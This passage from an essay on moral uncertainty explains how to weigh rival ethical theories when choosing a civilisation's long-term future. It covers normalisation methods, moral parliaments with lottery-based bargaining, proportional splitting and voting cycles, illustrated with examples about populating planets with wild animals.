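Philosophers have proposed more systematic ways to put theories on one scale. One is to treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, under this method, someone who learned in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought would have had to cut the weight she gave to the unbounded view by a factor of a billion, which they find absurd. Another method, *variance normalisation*,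 adjusts the scales so that values vary by the same amount on each view across a standard range of outcomes. A third is to compare the views in pairs, looking for something that has equal value on both.

They test these methods on a choice between two plans for the future. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. With equal credence in one unbounded view and two bounded ones, the cautious plan wins easily if we equalise the gap between extinction and the best future across the views. It wins only slightly under variance normalisation, and the ambitious plan wins easily under the pairwise method.

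High stakes don't always favour exclusion. A total utilitarian may think that leaving planets empty would be an astronomical loss, while someone with a suffering-focused view may think that filling them would be an astronomical risk. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that total utilitarianism is not the only unbounded view, so it doesn't automatically dominate when populations are very large. If we are unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism or an asymmetric view, even a single possible future is hard to evaluate.

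### Letting the views bargain

In a *moral parliament*, you imagine delegates for each moral theory, in proportion to your credence in it. They bargain and then vote, and you do what they decide. This method does not need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) first sketched the idea in print, as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. You then choose the option with the most votes, to avoid acting on a fringe view by bad luck. Real delegates would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but because these are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't.

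Suppose 60 delegates want to include the wilderness community and 40 want to exclude it first. Each side rates its favourite option 10 and the other side's 0. A compromise would seed the planets with plants and microbes now and add animals only after a review. The 60 rate this 6.5 and the 40 rate it 4.5. In the lottery, the 60 could expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the 40 could expect 0.4 × 10 = 4, so both sides prefer the compromise.

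Someone who maximised expected choiceworthiness on the same scales would include the community, because full inclusion scores 6 and the compromise scores 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 5.7. If the 40 delegates announced that the suffering at stake was a thousand times worse than anyone had assumed, she would switch to exclusion, but in the parliament they would still have 40 votes. This protects the parliament against fanaticism, but it also means that a theory can't get more votes when the stakes really are exceptional.

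A simpler idea is to divide the planets in proportion to credence, so that a theory with 60% credence directs 60% of them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive for charitable donations but show how it can go wrong. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Funding malaria nets would be better according to both theories, so imaginary representatives of the two theories would agree on the nets if they could bargain. A civilisation would make the same mistake if it paid one group to seed planets with wild animals and another to stop those animals breeding.

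Bargaining has its own difficulties. Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs with these preferences:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Include | Trial | Exclude |
| Experimenters | Trial | Exclude | Include |
| Opponents of animal testing | Exclude | Include | Trial |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer inclusion to a trial, two-thirds prefer a trial to exclusion, and two-thirds prefer exclusion to inclusion. Whichever option the parliament chose, most delegates would prefer one of the others, and the winner of a vote between two options would depend on which two were put to the vote. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major defect, but an almost unavoidable one for any method that avoids fanaticism.

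In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, by Cotton-Barratt and Hilary Greaves, a formal bargaining model does much of what its supporters hoped, but so does a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses the structure of each theory to set the scales. The paper leaves open which is better overall.

If the civilisation's parliament considers one value system at a time, suffering-focused delegates have nothing to offer in exchange for keeping animals off the wild planets. If it considers all the claims together, they could vote to give the temple builders as many lifeless moons as they like, in return for their supporters' votes for wild planets with only plants and microbes. But settling every claim at once would be so complicated that nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to.
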